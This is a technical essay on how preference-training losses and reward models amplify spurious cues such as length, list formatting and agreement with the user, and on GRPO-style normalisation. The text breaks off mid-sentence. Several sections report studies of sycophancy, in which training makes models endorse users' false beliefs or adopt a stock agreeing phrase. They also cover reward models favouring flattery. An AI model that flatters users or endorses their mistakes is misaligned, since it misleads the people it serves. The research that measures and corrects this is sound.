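Cross-entropy scores each response separately. The response with the cue is good with probability q, so its best score is log[q/(1 − q)]. The other response is good with probability 1 − q, so its best score is the negative of that. The first response's lead over the second is twice what it is under DPO, or 4.39 at q = 0.9, because the loss treats one comparison as two independent pieces of evidence. In a Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 4.39 would mean the response with the cue wins 98.8% of the time instead of 90%.

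The same calculation gives the following leads for other losses. Each lead is in units of the score its loss uses, so IPO's leads are β times the log-ratio.

| Loss | Best lead | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | (2q − 1)/2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| DPO | log[q/(1 − q)] | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| NCA | log[q/(1 − q)] | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| SimPO with a margin of 1 | (no simple formula) | 0.73 | 3.10 | 5.59 |
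| Cross-entropy | 2 log[q/(1 − q)] | 0.81 | 4.39 | 9.19 |
| APO-Zero | Unbounded if q > ½ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

Whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise therefore doesn't determine how strongly a model trained with it learns a cue. NCA is pointwise but gives the same lead as DPO, which is pairwise. SimPO, also pairwise, gives a larger lead because its margin requires extra separation between the two responses, whichever one is preferred.

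The factor of two for cross-entropy also depends on every pair differing in the cue. Suppose only half the pairs differ, and the rest are split evenly between pairs where both responses have the cue and pairs where neither does. DPO's best lead stays at 2.20, because the other pairs give no information about the cue. For cross-entropy, the share of good responses among those with the cue falls from 90% to 70%, and the lead drops to 1.69. With q at 0.9, cross-entropy learns the cue less strongly than DPO when fewer than about 62% of pairs differ in it.

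These leads are not forecasts for a real model. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best DPO run at 8B used a β of 0.003. At that β, a lead of 2.20 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of more than 700. One epoch is unlikely to produce a gap near that size, so the lead probably depends more on the length of training than on the formula. IPO's limit is also less protective than it looks, because at its tuned β of 0.001 it allows a gap of 400.

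Stopping early makes the losses more alike, because DPO and cross-entropy start out with equal pushes and the factor of two appears only later.

The formulas also assume that the model can learn a separate lead for each type of prompt. In the invented example from the section on measurement, longer answers won 80% of medical pairs and 30% of opinion pairs. They won half of all pairs combined, so a model that couldn't distinguish the two types would learn no lead. A model that distinguishes them imperfectly will learn too small a lead on both, and may apply the medical lead to legal questions, which were absent from the data.

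### From a small preference to a habit

A lead in the score matters because training turns it into a change in what the model writes. The best model under the penalised objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) before normalising. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to any feature that a response either has or lacks. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses with the feature, and m₀ the average over those without it. Then

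new odds of the feature = old odds × m₁/m₀

If the feature always brings the same lead d, the ratio is exp(d/β). (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the quantity called β here.)

Suppose the reference model endorses a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the endorsing response in 60% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, a fully optimised model would endorse the belief 94% of the time under DPO, 99.9% under cross-entropy and 40% under IPO. With β at 1, the DPO figure would be only 27%. If the reference model endorsed the belief only 0.1% of the time, DPO with β at 0.1 would raise that to about 5%, so the trained model would make the mistake far less often if the reference model rarely made it.

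When rewards vary among the responses that share a feature, strong and weak optimisation can have opposite effects on how common the feature becomes. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 1% score 1. Agreeing responses score lower on average, and training with β = 1 makes them rarer. With the stronger optimisation of β = 0.1, the few high-scoring responses dominate the average of exp(r/β), so agreement becomes more common, which a comparison of average scores would not reveal.

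The share of comparisons that agreement wins can also be misleading. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses has the same sign as the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. If agreement wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections but only 1% of the time against the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. Its average log-odds is still −0.09, because the large loss to the tenth correction outweighs the narrow wins over the other nine.

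### Agreement with a view in the prompt

Raters don't seem to favour agreement everywhere. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that responses matching the user's beliefs were more likely to win after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found a weaker effect in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy, and had GPT-4o write two answers to each, one more flattering than the other. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time. As judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Labels from language models may therefore contain a much stronger agreement cue than labels from people.

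Strong preferences on particular prompts can still average out to near 50%. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding a user's wrong guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses had the higher average score.

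They then used the reward models to pick the best of N responses from an ordinary fine-tuned model. As N grew, the selected response endorsed the mistake more often on prompts where endorsement had scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. The score gaps came from a different model's responses, so this is a fair test of whether they predict behaviour. However, the instructions to endorse or correct the mistake may have produced unusually blatant examples of both.

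These are the preferences of reward models, and some may result from the models failing to identify the right answer. A rater can also fail to identify it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that responses agreeing with the user are rated highest when the prompt's writer also judges the responses, since a user who holds a false belief will tend to mark down corrections of it. The helpful and harmless data were collected this way, but the conjecture is untested.

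Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief:

λ(x) = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

This is the smallest penalty that stops training from raising the endorsement rate on that prompt. In the 60% example, it equals DPO's lead of 0.41 and returns the model's endorsement rate to 20%. It doesn't correct endorsements that the reference model already made. Estimating λ for each prompt takes a lot of work and may not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief.

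Both versions need a way to detect endorsement and a way to tell whether the belief is false. Mistaking true beliefs for false ones would train the model to contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

### Length and what normalisation removes

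Length is an unusual cue because it also affects how a loss computes the score. DPO sums log-ratios over all the tokens in a response. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, a response of 100 tokens gains 10 and one of 300 tokens gains 30. With β at 0.1, the longer response then scores 2 higher, which corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. DPO can therefore fit a preference for long answers through very small changes per token.

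*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. Its variant of DPO rewrites the likelihood to separate the preference for verbosity from other preferences. The paper reports responses 10% to 40% shorter and better benchmark results.

SimPO normalises for length by using the average log-probability per token, so a gain of 0.1 per token raises the scores of a long response and a short one equally.

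Length normalisation matters more for SimPO than for DPO because SimPO has no reference model. If each token has a log-probability of −1, the unnormalised total for a 300-token response starts 200 below that for a 100-token response. With β at 0.01 and no margin, the initial score gap (chosen minus rejected) is −2 when the longer response was chosen and +2 when the shorter one was. The loss gradient with respect to this gap is about seven times as large in the first case, so the model learns mainly from pairs where the longer response was chosen, even if raters had no preference about length.

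This probably explains an experiment in *SimPO* (2024). When the chosen response was the shorter one, a model trained without length normalisation tended to give it a lower normalised score than the rejected response. The likelihood the model assigned to a response also rose strongly with its length. With normalisation, the chosen response scored higher on average at every length difference. Removing normalisation did more harm than any other design change tested.

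SimPO's length normalisation doesn't remove a preference for length from the labels. If longer answers win 80% of medical pairs, SimPO can still lower its loss by raising the average log-probability of the tokens in those answers. Raising that average by only 0.05 makes a 300-token answer about 3 million times more probable.

A developer can target the preference itself by adding a fixed term to a pairwise loss:

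−log σ(r_w − r_l + m(f_w − f_l))

Here f is 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter. The best lead for length becomes log[q/(1 − q)] − m, so setting m to 2.20 would reduce it to about zero when longer answers win 90% of the time. The fixed term accounts for the raters' preference for length, so the model doesn't need to learn it. The same term works for any cue that a program or a judge can label.

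R-DPO, a method by Park and colleagues, adds a length term to DPO. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), R-DPO and a length penalty on the reward shortened responses only slightly over repeated rounds of DPO. This result comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, but using a single length term for the whole dataset is crude regardless, because the effect of length differs between tasks. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, found that ordinary reward models trained on maths problems gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions. A term that counteracts a preference for long answers would worsen this bias against longer solutions.

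### Adding pairs in which the cue loses

A cue is also weaker when responses that have it are chosen less consistently. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of public preference data. When only one response was formatted as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for technical jargon. DPO's best lead is therefore 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon.

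Reward models trained on Skywork preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten to differ mainly in format. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models greatly amplified a bias, because even a tiny preference for lists would decide every comparison if the responses differed in nothing else. People also preferred the lists about as often as the models did. Jargon and vagueness were more worrying, since the models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of those pairs.

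To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected response in pairs where neither response had it. They then fine-tuned the models on these counterfactual pairs and some ordinary ones. The table shows how often the models disagreed with the human majority.

| Cue | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
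| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. With only 100 human-labelled pairs per cue, the three smaller changes could be noise. But the researchers also point out a plausible cause for the two increases. The models' preference for lists already matched people's, and their preference for agreement was weaker than people's, so neither needed lowering.

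If the response with the cue is chosen in a share q of N natural pairs, adding K pairs in which it is always rejected reduces that share to qN/(N + K). The share reaches one half when K = (2q − 1)N. For example, if the list is chosen in 65.5% of 1,000 pairs that differ in list format, adding 310 pairs cancels the preference. Adding 1,000 would reduce the share to 33% and teach the model to avoid lists.

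In practice the effect is weaker, because the rejected response was already worse before GPT-4o added the cue, and the model can attribute some of the loss to that. Pairs with the cue on both sides equally often would avoid the overcorrection. (Some methods instead add responses taken from other prompts.)

### Reward models that ignore a named cue

Causal reward modeling is meant to make the score independent of a cue without changing the data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty for any difference in how scores are distributed between responses with the cue and those without it. They tested an unconditional version, which compares all responses, and a conditional version, which compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

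Suppose a reward model scores good responses 1 and bad ones −1, and the cue appears in 80% of the good responses and 20% of the bad. Responses with the cue then average 0.6 and the others −0.6, although the model doesn't use the cue. The unconditional penalty would penalise the model for recognising quality, but the conditional one would not, because good responses score 1 with or without the cue.

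Wang and colleagues built a dataset much like this example. In 80% of pairs the chosen response began with "Yes, you are right." and in the other 20% the rejected one did. They trained Llama-3 8B with reinforcement learning on each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt:

| Reward model | Prompts on which all 50 responses used the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
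| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

If each response had independently used the phrase 80% of the time, as the chosen responses did, all 50 would have used it on about one prompt in 70,000. Training had made a common opening nearly universal. However, the users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can remove a stock phrase, which is easier than teaching a model to disagree with a user who is wrong.

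In a test on film reviews, where the training data linked positive reviews to a topic such as music, the conditional penalty reduced the bias, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from about 74% to 58%. On restaurant reviews, accuracy rose from about 70% to 99%. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between bias and accuracy to future work.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that forcing score distributions to match can erase real differences between responses. This is a fair criticism of the unconditional penalty. They instead train a small network to predict the cue, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal vectors for the pair, and train the reward model to make that prediction hard. This can catch relationships that a simple correlation would miss. *Debiasing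 Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects the reward model after training for length and for counts of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, works without being told what the cue is. It splits the model's internal representation of a response into two parts, computes the score from only one, and trains the other to contain nothing that predicts the raters' choices. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in the helpful and harmless data, then tested with the phrase equally common in both. The added phrase lowered accuracy by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and by 1.7 points for CausalRM.

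This is a large gain, but it's not obvious why the method should work. The phrase predicts the choice in training, so the objective favors keeping it in the part that computes the score. A limit on how much information that part can hold may discard the phrase anyway, but the same limit might also discard a useful feature.

### When the feature matters to the user

All these corrections can remove a real preference along with the artefact. Suppose half the prompts ask for a detailed explanation, and longer answers win 80% of those pairs because they're better. The other half are simple questions, where longer answers win 60% of pairs out of rater habit. Overall, longer answers win 70% of pairs, for a lead of 0.85. The table shows what happens when a developer subtracts this lead on every prompt.

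| Type of prompt | Lead in the data | Lead that should remain | Lead after the global correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed explanation | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| Simple question | 0.41 | 0 | −0.44 |

The corrected model undervalues detail where users want it, and prefers short answers on simple questions even when longer ones are just as good.

Something similar happens in real reward models. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Bu and colleagues found that two common corrections for length bias, balancing the lengths in the data and giving length a separate output, both reduced overall accuracy. On prompts where raters favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models trained on data curated against verbosity prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that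 suppressing one cue can lead training to favour correlated cues, so a model that can't gain from length may use lists instead.

The developer could avoid the errors in the table by correcting each type of prompt separately, subtracting 0.41 on simple questions and nothing on requests for detail. But this requires knowing how much of each lead is an artefact, which can't be learned from the labels alone. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that differences between raters can help. If all the raters care about the same real qualities and no irrelevant cue influences every rater, then under further assumptions, including linear rewards, those shared qualities can be recovered from the ratings. The condition on cues matters because a cue that every rater relied on would be indistinguishable from a real preference.

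Ng and colleagues' method does not need such diversity among raters if the developer names the cue in advance, but it keeps only what is statistically independent of that cue. If the developer named length, the method would also discard completeness wherever complete answers tend to be longer.

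## Reward models and online training

The corrections above can change which of two responses to the same prompt a reward model scores higher. A separate reward model also adds an offset to all its scores for a given prompt, and Bradley-Terry training does not determine that offset. The offset is harmless when a developer only ranks answers to one prompt, but it can cause problems when someone compares scores across prompts, including in some forms of reinforcement learning.

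Suppose a reward model gives two answers to prompt A scores of 5 and 4, and two answers to prompt B scores of 1 and 0. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates the answers itself. Training then makes each answer more or less probable according to its advantage, which is its score minus a baseline. The choice of baseline matters a great deal here:

| Answer | Score | Advantage over the overall mean (2.5) | Advantage over the prompt's own mean |
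|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| A, worse | 4 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| B, better | 1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| B, worse | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

With the overall mean as the baseline, training reinforces both answers to A, including the worse one, and discourages both answers to B, including the better one.

### Filters, ensembles and transformed scores

A filter that keeps every response with a score above 3 would keep both answers to A and neither answer to B. If the gap between the two prompts' scores comes from an offset that the training data never determined, the filter's selection is arbitrary.

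In practice, the offsets can be informative even when the training loss ignores them. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's filtering test on HelpSteer, subtracting prompt averages lowered helpfulness by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three reward models trained on comparisons and by 0.07 to 0.15 points for the three trained on ratings. The offsets are probably informative because one network scores every prompt. If it has learned to reward correct answers within prompts, it will probably also give higher scores to prompts whose answers are mostly correct.

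The models' main weakness as filters was still comparing responses across prompts. Selecting more responses from some prompts and fewer from others, without changing any ranking within a prompt, could have raised the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfect rankings within prompts would have added less than 0.06 points. Both figures are upper limits because they were calculated as if single human ratings were exact.

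Offsets also matter when developers combine several reward models to limit the damage from any one model's mistakes. A cautious rule is to use the lowest score any model gives each answer. Suppose three models score two answers to a prompt at (5, 4), (1, 0) and (−3, −2). Two of them score the first answer higher, but the second answer wins because its lowest score is −2 and the first answer's is −3. Both of these scores come from the third model, which alone determines the result because it happens to have the lowest offset.

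*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a small multiple of (r_w + r_l)² to the Bradley-Terry loss. Like the similar penalty in Cal-DPO, it pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. This makes different reward models comparable on the same prompt. But it also pulls the scores for prompts with good answers and prompts with bad answers towards the same level, so it could make a reward model a worse filter. Reward models trained on labels for single responses don't need the penalty.

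Any non-linear transformation of the scores is also sensitive to offsets. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms each score r into log σ(r) so that further gains count for less once an answer is good. Applying this directly to the example shrinks the one-point gap to 0.01 on prompt A and 0.38 on prompt B, and subtracting a prompt average afterwards can't undo the difference. The paper avoids this by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the transformation. If the worse answer is the reference for both prompts, both gaps become 0.38.

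### Baselines in reinforcement learning

Using the overall mean as the baseline is less harmful than it looks in the first table, because the errors average out. Suppose prompt A has only the two answers above, each with probability one half. The table shows how sampling each answer changes the logit of the better answer, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Sampled answer | Change with the overall mean | Change with A's own mean |
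|---|---|---|
| Better | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| Worse | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Average | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer gives the same average update, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one. But with the overall mean as the baseline, each update differs from the average by 1, four times the average itself. The offset therefore mainly adds noise rather than bias, and training needs many more samples to move reliably in the right direction. The offset cancels less completely in algorithms that reuse samples or clip large updates.

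According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), reinforcement learning typically normalises advantages across a whole batch. The four scores in the example have a standard deviation of 2.06, mostly because the two prompts differ. Dividing by it shrinks the gap between the answers to each prompt from 1 to 0.49. If the developer had first subtracted each prompt's mean, the standard deviation would have been 0.5 and the gap would have grown to 2. A higher learning rate can make up for the smaller gap, but it also magnifies the noise.

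PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm for RLHF, uses a learned baseline. A second network, the value model, predicts the final score from the prompt and the text so far. If it predicts 4.5 for prompt A and 0.5 for prompt B, subtracting these predictions removes the offsets just as effectively as subtracting the prompt means. But the value model has to learn every offset, including any arbitrary part. If it predicts 3.5 for prompt A, both answers to that prompt again get positive advantages.

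Training a value model takes a lot of compute, so many developers now use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. This cancels the prompt-specific offset exactly, whatever its source. It also removes information about how good the answers are overall. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that information, because it doesn't show which answer to a prompt is better, but a developer filtering data across prompts would.

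### Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation

GRPO then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With two answers, this turns every pair of different scores into +1 and −1, whether the scores were 5 and 4 or 5 and 4.99. Larger groups preserve the relative gaps between scores, but the advantages always have the same overall spread. On a prompt where all the answers are about equally good, GRPO may therefore amplify the reward model's noise.

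When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards is small on questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, so GRPO's division by it gives those questions more weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops both this division and the division by response length.

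Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the effect for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k))/G

Let D be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers, minus the same average over the incorrect ones. The GRPO update for the prompt is s · D, and the Dr. GRPO update is s² · D. For groups of eight, the multipliers are as follows:

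| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both methods give the largest multiplier to evenly split groups, but a group with one correct answer gets 66% of that multiplier under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. With very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Under GRPO's objective, a small improvement on a question the model solves 5% of the time counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time. Whether this is a fault depends on how much the developer cares about hard questions.

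Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to 215,608 maths problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 24.7% of the total gradient under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. The distortion is fairly modest at this common group size because many groups on such problems are entirely right or entirely wrong and contribute no gradient.

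These unanimous groups have an offset but no differences in score between answers. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of the problems would produce a unanimous group when eight answers are sampled, and 17% would even with 64. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples new ones. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes removing such problems before training. Its 7-billion-parameter model got 21.4% of the maths problems wrong in all 16 attempts and 32.4% right every time, which left 46.2% for training. A prompt's average score can therefore help a developer choose prompts, even though it doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

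The evidence from training is weaker than the mathematical argument. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that Dr. GRPO produced much shorter incorrect answers while preserving reasoning performance. However, Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, and removing the first is the more obvious explanation for the shorter answers.

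Bay and Yearick's simulation isolates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, but each of its 6,000 "prompts" is a single adjustable probability, and the prompts share no parameters. On the quarter of prompts that started out hardest, the final success rate was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. At the same learning rate, Dr. GRPO's updates are at most half as large as GRPO's, so slower training may explain some of the gap.

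### Learning the level from ratings

A developer who has ratings can train the reward model to predict them, which fixes the offset. Let e be the error for one response, meaning its score minus its rating, and let ē be the average error for the prompt. The squared error then splits into two parts:

average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + ē²

The first part concerns differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second concerns only their average level. Bradley-Terry training has no counterpart to the second part.

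Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what the second part of the loss contributes. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. One version used the full loss, another dropped the second part, and a third shuffled the average ratings between prompts. They used each model to select the best 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts.

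| Result | 0.6B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness gained by the full loss over dropping the level | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Helpfulness gained by the full loss over shuffling the level | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with the full loss | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Pairs ranked correctly without the level | 74.2% | 76.1% |

Learning the correct level improved selection but made the rankings within prompts slightly worse, by less than one percentage point. This fits the idea that learning offsets uses capacity that could have gone to ranking.

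But on HelpSteer2, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranked 68.1% of pairs correctly with the full loss and 65.0% without the level. The level helped even though HelpSteer2's ratings have an ICC of about zero, because a pair's average distinguishes ratings of 4 and 3 from ratings of 1 and 0, which gives the model more information about what a good response looks like. Responses selected with the full loss were also 0.18 points more helpful than those selected by a Bradley-Terry model.

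The benefit may be smaller for reinforcement learning that subtracts a group average, because this cancels the prompt's overall reward level. The full loss beat the shuffled version by 0.08 points in selecting across prompts, but by only 0.02 points in choosing the best of four responses to one prompt, where the interval included zero.

If detailed ratings are too expensive, coarse labels may be enough. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry scores give no reliable threshold for accepting a response. Its reward model predicts a probability for each point on a fixed rating scale, and labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" tie parts of that scale to absolute quality. Adding the labels raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points and lowered the score on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The gains in ranking were small and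 mixed, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure whether a fixed threshold works better.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Another way to determine the offsets is to ask raters to compare the quality of answers to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry difference then includes the gap between the two prompts' offsets. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains undetermined.

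In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) make a theoretical case for comparing responses to different prompts. They assume that raters make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality between two responses is larger. Gaps tend to be larger across prompts because average quality also differs from prompt to prompt. In one of their examples, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within them, their formula gives 72.5% for cross-prompt pairs.

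The argument also assumes that a rater's accuracy depends only on the gap in quality, whatever the prompts are. That's doubtful when a rater compares a recipe with a proof. A rater who is lenient about recipes would also introduce an offset that would cancel out if both responses answered the same prompt.

In the experiments, reward models rather than people labelled the pairs. Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on 40,000 pairs from the helpful or harmless data, with responses from six versions of Gemma and Llama. They used each small model to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and scored the chosen response with the reward model that had supplied the labels. Training on cross-prompt pairs gave better results than training on same-prompt pairs.

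The advantage of cross-prompt pairs depended on how similar the same-prompt responses were. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses to a prompt, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt pairs helped less but did no obvious harm. Random same-prompt pairs had gaps about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so the middle-ranked case is probably closer to ordinary data collection. However, a model labelled the data, so the experiments didn't include the errors human labellers can make when they are tired or confused by unrelated topics. The model may also have had arbitrary offsets of its own.

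Cross-prompt pairs are better suited to training a separate reward model than to DPO, because the β log Z(x) term cancels out of DPO's loss only when both responses share a prompt.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether reward models need the Bradley-Terry loss. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. One can therefore split each pair, train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won, and use its raw output as the score. With a neural network as the classifier, this is the plain pointwise loss applied to a reward model. Classifier training generally beat Bradley-Terry training and lost less accuracy as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

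Gorbatovski and colleagues found the opposite for direct alignment of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Sun and colleagues trained small predictors on fixed embeddings instead of training the language model. Noisy labels may also favour the pointwise loss.

### Which offline findings carry over

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on fixed pairs. In online training, the model being trained produces the responses, so the data change as it improves. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two settings using the same IPO loss. It trained T5 models, mostly with 770 million parameters, on four preference datasets. The online runs used fresh pairs, labelled by a preference model that had been trained on the same data. The online models generally produced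 better responses than the offline models at the same distance from the reference model, and their best results were higher.

Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the original dataset's chosen responses, occurred both offline and online but was larger offline. It matters less online because training can move probability to better responses that the dataset doesn't contain.

Their results also suggest that ranking accuracy may be a poor way to judge a loss. Offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online models ranked about 50% or fewer correctly and still wrote better responses. Even among the offline models, accuracy had little relation to response quality. This weakens the capacity explanation for the advantage of pairwise losses for offline training as well, because that explanation depends on more accurate ranking leading to better answers.

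The experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues gives direct evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify cues, because training made a common opening phrase nearly universal. Comparing each answer with the group average can't prevent this, because the phrase raises one answer's score above another's in the same group.

The advantage of pairwise over pointwise losses lacks this kind of support. Tang and colleagues tested only IPO and a method that fine-tunes on the better of two responses. The work on GRPO and Dr. GRPO compares ways of normalising rewards, which is a different question. Han and colleagues used a pointwise reward model in reinforcement learning for Meta's chatbot but had no pairwise model to compare it with.

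The gap may be smaller in online training. A pointwise loss can push down both responses to a prompt. If both are fresh samples from the current model, an equal push on every sample has no effect on average, just as the overall mean did no lasting harm in the example above. Real pushes depend on the responses' scores, so the cancellation would be incomplete. A fair test would train the same starting model once with DPO and once with binary cross-entropy, both on fresh pairs labeled by the same rater, and check whether the gap is smaller than with fixed pairs.

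## Experiments that separate preference from artefact

A comparison on fresh pairs requires new training runs, but developers can answer many questions about bias with less compute. With a trained reward model, or a DPO model and its implicit reward, they can change the prompt or one feature of a response and measure how the scores change. Retraining a reward model on altered data takes more compute, and a fair comparison of two losses can take more than a hundred runs.

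### Scoring a pair under the wrong prompt

The easiest test is to replace a pair's prompt with one from elsewhere in the dataset and score both responses again. Suppose a long answer to a question about ibuprofen doses scores 1.4 higher than a short one. The invented gaps below show what should happen under other prompts.

| What the score rewards | Own prompt | Other medical prompts | Prompts on other subjects |
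|---|---|---|---|
| Answering this question well | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Length, on any prompt | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Length, on medical prompts | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |

An offset changes none of these gaps. It shows up instead as a change in the pair's average score when the prompt changes.

Most versions of the test draw the replacement prompts at random, so a cue tied to one type of prompt can pass. If a tenth of the prompts are medical, for example, the average gap in the last row is only 0.14, which looks almost the same as a real preference. Drawing some replacements from the same type and some from other types exposes the cue, but a justified preference for detail in medical answers would give the same pattern.

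Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, ran the random version on QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, using two of its training datasets. The reward gaps under other prompts still centred on their original values. They argue that ordinary training allows this because nearly every pair contains different responses, so a model can widen each gap and reduce the loss without using the prompt.

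A score gap that survives under the wrong prompt is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the preferences are artefacts. As with a classifier that sees only the responses, some of the gap may reflect faults that are visible without the prompt, such as broken code. The test can also miss an artefact. A reward model that relies heavily on length when responses are on topic will show no gap under the wrong prompt if it gives every off-topic response the same very low score.

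A stricter test uses prompts that should reverse the preference. *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four responses in different styles and has a language model write a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each response should win under its own prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four in the same order every time and get half the comparisons right. Two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 70% and 65%, so they do use the prompt, but often not enough. Since these prompts ask for a style explicitly, the results are weaker evidence about preferences that users leave unstated.

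### Splitting the score in two

Mao and colleagues turn the test into a measurement. They write the score as r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y), where r₂ depends only on the response. For a pair with score gap Δ(x), the prompt-free gap Δ₂ is the number that satisfies

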